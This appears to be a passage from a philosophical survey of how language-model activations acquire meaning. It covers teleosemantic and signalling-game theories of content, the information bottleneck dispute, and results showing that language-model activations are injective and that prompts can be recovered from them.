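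Other critics doubt that content depends on success. In a 2021 response to Shea, Rupert points out that psychologists use representations to explain delusions, doodles and people's refusal to eat fudge shaped like faeces. Someone shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may also be more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture, which seems to be neither a success nor a failure. Shea could say that the representations involved got their contents from more successful uses. Rupert replies that Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and the processing may differ between the ordinary and the odd cases.

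### Functions from training

Several philosophers have applied this approach to language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the internal states of a model that learns only from text can be about things outside language if they meet two conditions. The states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it.

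The informational condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so patterns in their writing carry information about it. The link is indirect, but in a 2023 draft, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having come into contact with it. They have learned about it from others, as the model has.

To show that a model's internal states have functions, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. In one common method, people rank the model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness, a second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. The language model's immediate task is still to produce the next token, but this training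 also gives it the function of producing true statements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if an internal state survives the training because it carries information that helps the model answer correctly, then the state has the function of carrying that information. The model can then misrepresent the world by failing to do what the training selected it to do.

They are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. Their best case is a model trained on board game moves, which may come to track the pieces' positions because this helps it predict the next move. They also think that seeing images or controlling a robot's body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A model that receives pixels might still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never selected for anything else.

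A resemblance between a model's activations and the world would not be enough to give the activations content either, because some mapping between two sets of things is almost always easy to find. Researchers have found, for example, that some models arrange colour words roughly as colours are arranged. For such a correspondence to ground content, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly requires that the model exploit it to perform a task successfully.

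*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* starts from the same kind of theory but concludes that activations represent statistics about which words occur together until fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Suppose the people ranking answers all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and reward the model for saying so. Coelho Mollo and Millière's view implies that the model's states may misrepresent Australia, whereas this paper's view implies that they correctly represent what people believe.

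Shea's rule seems to favour the rival view here. The people ranking the answers reward what they believe to be true, and the truth affects the reward only because their beliefs are usually correct. So their beliefs explain the reward without relying on a further correlation. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger case with recent models that control robots, whose training ties what the model perceives and does to whether its actions succeed. A robot that misjudges where a cup is will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone believes.

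The dispute matters less for the French direction, because people are rarely wrong about whether a text is in French.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the appeal to selection altogether. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so natural selection ties its states directly to flies. Training selects a language model for producing adequate language, and any connection the model has with the world comes through the people who judge its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about uranium does not answer this, because it concerns how information reaches the model, not what training selects for. But children also learn many words from adults who correct them. If a rater's approval cannot give a state the function of tracking birds, it is not obvious that a teacher's approval can. Cojocariu would say that the child has already encountered birds and attaches the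 word to that experience. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference requires this human kind of involvement, although it also raises the concern that a historical chain leading back to an object may be too thin a basis for reference.

Usher also questions whether a neuron's history determines what it represents. In experiments Usher describes, monkeys learned to tell cats from dogs, and some of their neurons came to respond to cats. After the monkeys learned a new task, some of these neurons responded to long-legged animals instead. Usher thinks the neurons then represented long-legged animals, because that is what they now correlated with. A defender of history could say that the most recent training determines content, but Usher replies that this choice implicitly relies on what the neurons do now.

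*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* keeps functions but bases them on what people use a system for. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if training rewarded it only for predicting text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this use, even if nobody knows about it. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but the paper argues that forming them was still the minerals' function. It also argues that this account suits researchers who study neural networks, because they mostly want to explain how a model performs the tasks we now give it.

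On this account, the same direction can have different contents for different users. Suppose one company uses the model to send letters to its French-speaking staff, and another uses it to find documents that need a font with accented characters. The weights and readings are the same, but the direction would have the function of indicating French in the first company and accented text in the second. Egan's objection has less force against this account, because it openly makes content depend on people's purposes.

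## Signalling games: content fixed by senders and receivers

In theories that explain content through training or use, a signal is something that one part of a system produces and another part acts on. Signalling games model this arrangement mathematically. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in 1969, and Skyrms and others have since used them to explain how signals get their content.

In the simplest game, the world is in one of two states. A sender observes the state and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong.

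Lewis used the term "signalling system" for a pair of strategies that always produces the right act. This game has two, because the sender can use signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2, or the reverse, as long as the receiver responds accordingly. Nothing about the signals favours either system, so their meaning is a matter of convention.

### Meaning from trial and error

Lewis assumed that the players choose their strategies rationally. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaces rational choice with learning or natural selection, so the players can be as simple as bacteria. In one of his models, the sender has an urn for each state, containing a red ball for one signal and a black ball for the other. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act is right for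 the state, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn.

Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, and by chance the sender draws red and the receiver responds with act 1. Both add a ball for the choice they made. The next time the state is 1, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.61, up from 0.5. Black is also now the better signal for state 2, because it still leads to the right act in that state half the time, while red does so only a third of the time. Skyrms and three colleagues proved that if the states are equally likely, this process reaches a signalling system with probability one.

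Natural selection can produce the same result. In the standard model, a strategy followed by a share x of the population spreads or shrinks at the rate

dx/dt = x × (u − m)

Here u is what the strategy earns on average, and m is the mean for everyone. Strategies that do better than the mean spread.

Signalling is less certain to evolve when one state is much more common. If state 1 occurs 90 percent of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always does act 1 is right 90 percent of the time, and the sender gains nothing by matching signals to states. The result can be a pooling equilibrium, in which the signals do not distinguish the states and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Skyrms reports in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that, with a small amount of mutation, signalling still evolves if the more common state has a probability below about 0.78,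 but not always if the probability is higher. Larger payoffs in the rare state can also help, since an animal that ignores a rare predator may die. Similarly, French makes up only a tenth of the researcher's prompts, but a model that ignored it would predict French text very badly.

With three states, three signals and three acts, players can get stuck even when the states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 sometimes with act 1 and sometimes with act 2, and to the other signals with act 3. The players succeed two thirds of the time. A sender who tried signal 2 in state 2 would get act 3, and a receiver who tried act 2 in response to signal 2 would always be wrong. Skyrms reports that 4.7 percent of simulations ended in this pattern, called partial pooling,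 and that none did once the simulations included a little mutation.

### Skyrms's two kinds of content

Skyrms takes the informational content of a signal M to be the complete list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the states:

⟨ log₂ (P(S₁ | M) / P(S₁)), log₂ (P(S₂ | M) / P(S₂)), … ⟩

Each entry is the pointwise mutual information between the signal and one state. If the states are "French" and "another language", in that order, the content of the "on" reading is ⟨2.76, −1.49⟩ and the content of "off" is ⟨−4.10, 0.14⟩. Reversing the direction would swap these two lists but leave the mutual information unchanged.

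Skyrms derives propositional content, a claim that something is so, from the list of numbers by looking at which states the signal rules out. If a signal reduces a state's probability to zero, the entry for that state is minus infinity, and the signal's propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. "On" rules out neither state, so its propositional content is only the trivial "French or another language". If only French prompts can pass the raised threshold, a high reading has the list ⟨3.32, −∞⟩ and the propositional content "French".

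Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that this kind of content can never be false. A false high reading would have to rule out other languages and yet sometimes occur with a prompt in one of them. But Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, so a signal rules out a state only if it never occurs in that state. If a German prompt ever produces a high reading, the probability of another language given a high reading is above zero, so the reading doesn't have the content "French" and can't be false in that way.

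### Birch's repair

Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content depends on the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, the sender uses a different signal for each state.

Birch illustrates this with the Sir Philip Sidney game. The sender is either healthy or needy and can signal to a donor, who decides whether to give it water. Signalling lowers the sender's fitness. For some fitness values, there is an equilibrium in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the donor sometimes responds with water. The signal rules out neither state, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But if signalling lowered fitness enough, only needy senders would signal. On Birch's account the signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

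The French direction is on for 95 percent of French prompts and 5 percent of other prompts, which we can plot as the point (0.95, 0.05). The two separating arrangements are (1, 0), where the direction is on only for French, and (0, 1), where it is on only for other languages. The point is 0.07 from the first and 1.34 from the second, so "on" means French, and the 45 "on" signals for other prompts are false.

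Birch's account also keeps the two principles that led Dretske to require certainty. Because the relevant probabilities at a separating equilibrium are all 0 or 1, information passes along a chain of signals without loss, and a signal that carries two pieces of information also carries their conjunction.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, object that the nearest separating equilibrium may differ greatly from what the players do. In the partial pooling example, suppose that in state 3 the sender uses signal 3 in 99 percent of cases and signal 2 in the rest, and that the receiver nearly always responds to signal 1 with act 1. The smallest change that would separate the states is to reassign signal 2 to state 2. Birch's account then implies that signal 2 means state 2, although the sender uses it only in state 3.

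Skyrms and Barrett would instead look at how players use a signal when their interests coincide. "Wolf" gets its meaning from villagers who want to warn each other, so the boy who cries wolf for fun says something false. In a game where interests always coincide, Skyrms and Barrett allow occasional mistakes if behaviour is close to an equilibrium. The French direction seems close enough to an equilibrium for them to agree with Birch about it.

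### Functional content

A signal can carry perfect information and still be useless, as when the sender uses a different signal for each state but the receiver always responds with the wrong act. Skyrms's lists are the same in this case as when the receiver always responds correctly. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, therefore define a second kind of content, which depends on why the players keep using the signal. It is closely related to the unmediated explanatory information in Shea's later book.

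Their definition applies only at an equilibrium that some process of selection maintains, and only to signals that the receiver does not treat like all the others. The baseline is the average payoff when the receiver chooses the best single act and ignores all signals. For each state, they calculate

x = P(state | signal) × (payoff in that state − baseline)

and set x to zero if the payoff does not exceed the baseline. Dividing each x by their total gives the functional content, a list of numbers that add up to one. (If the sender and receiver gain different amounts, the smaller gain counts.) To make comparison easy, they write informational content as the probabilities of the states after the signal. This also meets Scarantino's complaint that Skyrms records only the changes.

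In one of their cases, there are three equally likely states but only two signals. The players receive these payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the best arrangement, the sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and signal 2 in state 3. The receiver responds to signal 1 with act 1 and to signal 2 with act 3. After signal 1, states 1 and 2 are equally likely, so its informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, that is, "state 1 or state 2".

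Without signals, the receiver would do best with act 3, which has an average payoff of (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4. Act 1 yields 7 in state 1, 3 more than this baseline, and 4 in state 2, which is no improvement. So only state 1 helps explain why the players keep responding to signal 1 as they do, and the signal's functional content is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "state 1".

By this definition, signal 1 seems to be false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, even though the sender is doing the best it can with two signals. This result is a little odd, and it depends on the exact payoffs. If act 1 yielded 4.5 in state 2, the functional content would be ⟨0.86, 0.14, 0⟩, or "state 1 or state 2", and the signal would always be true.

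The definition works more naturally for lies. Shea and colleagues describe males who can signal high quality at some loss to themselves, and some low-quality males also send the signal. Females who respond by mating gain only if the male is of high quality, so the signal's functional content is that he is, and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. However, in some games where signalling lowers the sender's payoff, some equilibria have signals that separate the states perfectly but leave both players worse off than they would be without signals. These signals have no functional content, whereas Birch's account gives them a definite content.

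Suppose the later layers of the language model use the French direction to decide whether to predict French words, and score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without the direction, their best strategy would be never to predict French, which would score 0.9 on average. When the direction is on, they predict French, which scores 1 for French prompts and 0 for the rest. The informational content of "on" is ⟨0.68, 0.32⟩, but its functional content is ⟨1, 0⟩, or "French". The false alarms therefore count as false on this account too, provided the network is at something like an equilibrium.

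### Who divides up the states?

These calculations all start from a list of states that someone has drawn up. Birch calls the choice of list the partition problem. For example, vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. The call is false if leopards and cheetahs are listed as separate states, but true if they are listed as a single state, "large cat".

The French direction has the same problem. Suppose the researcher divides her prompts into accented and unaccented text instead of French and other languages. The direction is on for 96 percent of the accented prompts and about 1 percent of the others, which is even closer to a separating equilibrium. Birch's account would then imply that "on" means accented text. If she divides them into French, Spanish and everything else, "on" has the informational content ⟨2.76, 1.84, −2.27⟩. The two readings, "on" and "off", cannot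 separate these three states.

Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, distinguishes how many states a model should have from what those states should stand for. In a model of vervet alarm calls, three states could stand for eagles, leopards and snakes, or equally for feathers, spotted fur and snakeskin. If the modeller chooses between these, what a vervet's call means depends on the modeller, which seems wrong. If some other principle determines the choice, such as which differences affect the monkeys' survival, then that principle serves as a theory of meaning. Either way, Artiga argues, the success of these models does not show that meaning is just a kind of information.

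This argument is strong against Skyrms but much less damaging to Shea and colleagues, who already hold that content depends on payoffs as well as information. Artiga says his main arguments do not target functional content. But payoffs may not provide a usable list of states either. Birch considers treating two states as one if they have the same payoffs under all circumstances, and worries that hardly any states in nature would. The difficulty is worse for a language model. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the actual next token, and a French recipe and a French weather report need different next tokens. Payoffs would therefore divide French into a vast number of states. The functional content of "on" would be a very long list of kinds of text, which the researcher would then have to summarise as "French".

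### Layers as senders and receivers

Researchers already train neural networks to play signalling games. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), one network observes an object and sends a sequence of integers, and another has to pick out the object from a set of candidates. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) treats image compression as a game in which a sender turns an image into a short code and a receiver rebuilds the image from the code. One could extend this approach slightly by treating the early layers of a language model as a sender and the later layers as a receiver.

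Much of the signalling model also applies to the layers of a neural network. Training adjusts all the layers to reduce a single measure of error, the loss, which corresponds to the common interest of sender and receiver. The layers also adapt to each other, since the usefulness of what an early layer computes depends on what later layers do with it. Their signals are conventional too. If we renumber the neurons in a hidden layer and rearrange the weights on both sides to match, the network computes the same function, just as swapping the two signals in Lewis's game leaves the payoffs unchanged.

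The common interest also removes one of Birch's reasons for not basing content on functions. An animal that lies may be functioning perfectly well, so he argues that we cannot explain all false signals as malfunctions. Errors in a network are not lies, because one layer cannot benefit by misleading another.

The comparison is weaker for acts. A vervet that hears an alarm call runs up a tree, which may save it. A layer in the middle of a network only produces more activations, and the loss depends on the final output. The closest of Skyrms's models is the chain in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008). A sender signals to an intermediary, who signals to a receiver, and only the receiver's act produces a payoff. We could treat everything after layer 20 as the receiver and the model's prediction as its act, but we could equally well start the receiver after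 layer 21.

Networks also learn differently from Skyrms's sender, which learns only whether a round succeeded and changes its own urns. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. For a weight in an early layer, that calculation depends on the weights of the later layers, and a single update then changes them all. So training can make changes that neither player could profitably make alone. In partial pooling, for example, both players would gain if the sender began to use signal 2 only for state 2 at the same time as the receiver began to respond to it with act 2. Since each update is small, training may not find such a change. But because training can change both sides at once, an equilibrium in Lewis's sense does not quite describe where training ends, and functional content needs some substitute for it.

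Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, reaches a similar conclusion about brains. He discusses monkeys that watched a cloud of moving dots and earned a reward for looking in the direction most of the dots were moving. On one account, neurons in one brain area represent how probable each direction is at that instant, neurons in a second area add up this evidence over time, and a third stage selects the most probable direction. This supports Skyrms's idea that a signal's content can be a list of probabilities and not just a claim that something is so.

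But the neurons' activity also carries information about the light on the retina, the number of dots and where the monkey is about to look. Shea argues that the content is the probabilities of the directions, because the brain's reliance on that information explains how the monkey earns its rewards. Inaccurate representations do not explain success, so saying instead that the first area represents, very inaccurately, the direction that will earn a reward would not explain how the monkey earns them.

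Shea adds that this is not a straightforward signalling game, and that the second area does not fix the content of the first by acting as its receiver. The function of the whole system grounds content, and each part contributes by tracking something relevant to the task. This account fits a language model better than a game between two layers does, because the loss measures the performance of the whole model. It also matters less where we draw the line between sender and receiver. We still have to say what the whole model's task is, and for a model trained to predict text, that might be predicting words or answering questions.

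In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory studies one algorithm that turns each word into a vector, and keeps closer to the idea of a receiver, or consumer. Mallory argues that these vectors both describe something and direct what happens next, much as an alarm call indicates a predator and prompts an escape. On this view, they describe the contexts in which words appear, so the vector for "eagle" would be about the contexts of that word rather than about eagles.

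## Where the probabilities come from in a deterministic network

Every theory so far relies on probabilities, such as the 0.68 probability that a prompt is French when the French direction is on. But a trained network is deterministic unless someone adds randomness. If the researcher runs one of her German prompts a million times, the direction will be on every time or off every time. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, but it computes these outputs deterministically too. So it is not obvious what 0.68 is a probability of.

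The uncertainty appears only when she reasons backwards, from the reading to the prompt. Given the prompt, the probability of "on" is 0 or 1, but given "on", the prompt could be any of 140, of which 95 are French. The 0.68 probability that the prompt is French therefore depends on how often each prompt occurs and on how much of the activation she ignores. If she used the whole activation instead of a single thresholded reading, it might fit only one prompt, which would leave no uncertainty.

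### Constant or infinite information

A mapping is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. If the mapping from prompts to activations at some layer is injective, each activation determines which prompt produced it, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the prompts. For 100,000 equally likely prompts, this is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, in every layer where the mapping is injective, and it does not change during training. The same holds for any property that the prompt determines. Each of these layers has 0.47 bits of information about whether one of the researcher's prompts is French, which is the full entropy of that property. An injective network with random weights would also have 0.47 bits, although it has learned nothing about French.

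With continuous inputs, a network's output can carry infinite information about the input. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the network doubles it. Identifying which of 1,024 equal intervals contains the input takes 10 bits, and identifying which of about a million takes 20. We can identify the interval from the output however narrow we make the intervals, so the information has no upper limit.

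*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that both results hold for deterministic networks whose neurons apply a strictly increasing function, except for a negligible set of weights in the discrete case. Such a network can store the differences between inputs as extremely small differences in its activations, so even a layer with very few neurons need not lose information.

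### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to use mutual information to explain why neural networks learn so well. The computer scientist Naftali Tishby had proposed that a good representation Z of an input X keeps what X reveals about the target Y, such as the correct label, and discards the rest. Formally, it minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth compared with a bit of compression. Tishby called this the information bottleneck.

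Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities for each layer of a small network during training and reported two phases. At first, each layer's information about the input and the label rose quickly. Once the training error was small, the information about the input began to fall slowly. They attributed this fall to randomness in the usual training method, which bases each update on a small sample of the data, and argued that the fall helps networks do well on new inputs.

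The information has to be constant, and Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced its reported fall to the method of measurement. The network had 4,096 equally likely inputs. To estimate the information, the original study divided each neuron's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. The neurons applied the tanh function, which flattens out as its output nears −1 or 1. It turns 2, 3 and 5 into 0.964, 0.995 and 0.9999, which all belong in the top bin. As the weights grow during training, more outputs end up in the top and bottom bins, and the estimate falls. For a single neuron with very large weights, it falls to about one bit, even though the exact outputs still distinguish the inputs.

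Saxe and colleagues then replaced tanh with the more widely used ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The estimated information in the ReLU layers rose throughout training, and the network still did well on new inputs. Some tanh networks showed compression but did poorly on new inputs. Compression also appeared when each update used all the data, which removes the randomness that had been proposed as its cause.

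Their more general objection is that the bins are not part of the network and are therefore "somewhat arbitrary". The same is true of noise that a researcher adds only to get a finite figure. Networks that compute the same function can then get different scores. For example, one network might multiply its hidden activity by 10 and divide by 10 in the next layer. Its output stays the same, but a fixed amount of noise now blurs the hidden activity less, so the measured information is higher.

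Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues supported part of Tishby's idea. They trained a network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The measured information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, although the total information about the inputs did not fall. The decrease happened while the network was learning about the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

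Goldfeld and colleagues responded by putting the noise into the network itself. They added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during and after training, so the same input no longer always gave the same activation. The mutual information is then finite and depends on the weights. It roughly measures how many clusters of activations remain distinguishable despite the noise. In recognising handwritten digits, their networks made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. A little noise therefore hardly affected performance, and it also left the hidden activations similar to those of the ordinary network.

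In some of these noisy networks, the information about the input did fall during training, because the activations of inputs from the same class moved closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in deterministic networks and showed that the binned estimates had been measuring it. When they made the bins small enough, the estimate for the original network settled at 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs.

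So Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed a real change in how the activations were arranged, but not a loss of information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that a network operates with from noise that is present only in the measurement. The distinction also matters for theories of content, because probabilities that come from the first kind of noise are facts about the network, while those from the second kind depend on the researcher's choices.

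The dispute continues. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the evidence for a compression phase remains inconsistent because the information is hard to estimate. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warn that this information can be infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones.

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the standard measure with one based on synergy, the information that several features provide only in combination. For instance, either of two binary digits alone may tell you nothing about whether they differ, but both together tell you the answer. The new measure shows compression for five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure shows it only for tanh. The paper still uses bins to estimate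 the new measure, because other methods would be too slow to run throughout training.

In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) instead track how much the activations for one class differ from those for the others. This is closer to what the researcher wants to know about French. But as they point out, their measure is also infinite if one class produces activations that the others never do.

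In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) examined the openly released language model OLMo2 7B at successive stages of training. They found that the information its activations carried about the input rose early and then slowly fell. In models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, it fell little late in training. To get finite figures, they scaled every activation to the same length and recorded how closely it lined up with a set of randomly chosen directions, which is a softer form of binning. They represented the input by a single token in most analyses, and never by more than four. The decline they measured was therefore in the information that an activation's approximate direction gives about a few tokens of text, and the exact activation could still have distinguished every prompt from every other.

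### A different activation for every prompt

It almost certainly does, according to Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, in a standard language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. The proof assumes that

- the vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite;
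- every component of the model is a real-analytic function, which is a very strong kind of smoothness;
- the weights start as random numbers from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution; and
- training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps of ordinary size.

The distance between two prompts' activations depends on the network's weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have zero probability of landing in it, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility, and such a choice always exists. For example, if the prompts differ at the fifth token, we can set an attention head to copy that token's contents to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts,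 so the probability that any pair has identical activations is also zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot squash the region into the thin set where activations coincide.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia and computer code and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two activations were 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision, and in the last layer they were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

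They also reconstructed 100 prompts, token for token, from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and some were random strings. Their algorithm took 28 seconds per prompt on average, but it used the activations at all 20 positions. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries different tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials.

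Someone who has only the activation at the last position can't use this shortcut. If they had to try whole prompts, they would have about 10⁹⁴ to choose from. Nikolaou and colleagues leave this version of the problem to future work. Their recovery experiment therefore shows that the activations at all positions together carry the prompt. The evidence that the last activation alone carries it comes from the theorem and the failure to find collisions.

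In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a different search method on the same model, again using every position. They recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent when they searched for longer and considered more candidate tokens. Most of the mistakes involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Since the wider search removed nearly all the mistakes, the missing information must have been in the hidden states. In a direct comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered every prompt.

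Other kinds of network may lose information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine networks that classify images. For each layer, they trained a simple decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. Among layers that combine neighbouring positions, the decoders accounted for nearly all the variation in the first layer's input but, in seven of the networks, only 10 to 40 percent of the variation in the last layer's input. This is partly because the networks mostly use ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero, and partly because some layers have fewer outputs than inputs. But larger decoders recovered more from such layers, so these figures are lower limits on the information in the outputs.

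### Rounding

The theorem about language models treats activations as lists of real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers round these numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) studies how much rounding an injective mapping can survive. Shifting every activation by less than half the distance between the closest two cannot make any two coincide, but larger shifts might.

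Von Strauss tested this by rounding the activations of several models after computing them. He found no collisions with 8 bits per number, which allow 256 levels. With 4 bits, which allow only 16, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The levels had to cover the largest value in the layer, and he notes that a few extreme values can make the steps between levels very coarse. Rounding can then remove much of the difference between two prompts' activations, even though each activation in that model has 4,096 numbers and so still has room for 16,384 bits.

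Nikolaou and colleagues also tried 4-bit rounding and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights, which gives a slightly different network whose activations can still vary finely. In von Strauss's test, the model ran as usual and only his copy of its activations was rounded. The collisions therefore limit what someone could learn from the copy, but do not show that the model lost any information. Like the bins in the bottleneck dispute, the rounding was part of the measurement. If a model rounded its activations to 4 bits before passing them to the next layer, the loss would be part of its operation.

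Real computers always round numbers to some extent. Von Strauss ran the models with 16 bits per number, so an activation of 4,096 numbers has at most 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some of these prompts must produce the same activation. The model accepts much longer prompts, so on a real computer it cannot be injective over all the prompts it accepts. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody will type, which helps explain why no one found a collision among samples of ordinary text.

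### The whole activation on the strict view

If the mapping is injective, a whole activation at the last token easily meets Dretske's standard. Given the activation, the probability of the actual prompt is 1. The activation therefore carries the information that this was the prompt, and also every fact that the prompt guarantees, such as its being in French, as long as the fact was not certain beforehand. (A prompt consisting only of the word "table" does not guarantee any one language.)

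The probability of French given the whole activation of a French prompt is 1 regardless of how often each prompt occurs, whereas the probability given "on" depends on what proportion of the prompts are French.

However, the activation does not carry facts that the prompt leaves open. A prompt in French does not guarantee that its author lives in France, and a prompt containing the claim that a bridge has collapsed does not guarantee that it has. An activation at an earlier position carries only the text up to that point, because a language model of this kind does not use later text to compute it.

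Collisions with gibberish need not be a serious problem for Dretske. If a French prompt shared its activation with a string of 4,000 random English tokens, he could say that the random string was not a relevant alternative. This seems more reasonable than ignoring the possibility that children rang the doorbell, because children sometimes do.

A bigger worry is that the strict view now assigns the same content to every activation at the last token. Dretske's rule is that content is the most specific fact carried, and here that fact is always that the prompt was exactly this one. This is true in every layer, whether the network is trained or has random weights. A researcher who asks where in the network information about French appears will find that it was there from the start. Dretske could reply that the network carries this information only in analog form at first, and that the interesting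 question is where it converts it into digital form. This seems right, but it means that strict information alone explains very little about what the network has learned.

### What 0.68 could be a probability of

A single activation reading is compatible with several prompts, so interpreting it still requires a probability. The most natural interpretation of this probability is a frequency among the researcher's prompts, which changes with the mix of prompts she chooses.

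Shea's theory gives her a reason to prefer some populations to others. For him, a correlation matters if it holds for a single reason and helps explain how the network succeeds at its task. She should therefore count the texts that shaped the direction during training and those that the network now processes. Her test set matters only if it resembles them. Scarantino could accept a frequency from any population, as long as she includes it in the background data.

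Frequencies are of limited use to Dretske because whether a reading carries strict information about French depends on which prompts are possible, not on how common they are. If nine tenths of the prompts were French, the probability of French given "on" would be 0.994, but it could not reach 1 while any false alarm remained possible.

Noise could be another source of probability. If a network operates with noise, as brains do, the same prompt can produce different readings. Shea could accept probabilities from this source, because the noise affects how well the network performs. He could not accept probabilities that depend on bins found only in a researcher's analysis, because those bins don't help explain why the network succeeds. Scarantino could accept both, because a researcher's background data can include the fact that she rounded the numbers.

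Built-in noise would be a serious problem for Dretske. Goldfeld and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, so any activation could have come from any prompt. As with the boiler gauge, the probability of any particular language given the activation would never be exactly 1, so even a tiny amount of this noise would remove all strict information about the prompt's language. Rounding is less of a problem for him because its errors have a maximum size.

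Alternatively, 0.68 might be how confident someone should be if they know only the researcher's counts and that the direction is on. On this interpretation, the network itself contains no uncertainty. This fits Scarantino's view that evidence determines probabilities. It also explains why the researcher learns nothing about the language of a prompt she typed herself from reading the activation.

Treating the probabilities as a reader's rational degrees of belief works less well for whole activations. Suppose a reader knows all the weights and can see the activation, but cannot feasibly work out the prompt. Her evidence logically settles what the prompt was, and the standard theory of rational belief requires her to be certain of whatever her evidence settles. The rational probability that the prompt was in French is therefore 0 or 1, even if finding out which would take longer than the age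 of the universe. To count her uncertainty as reasonable, we need a notion of information that takes account of what she can compute.

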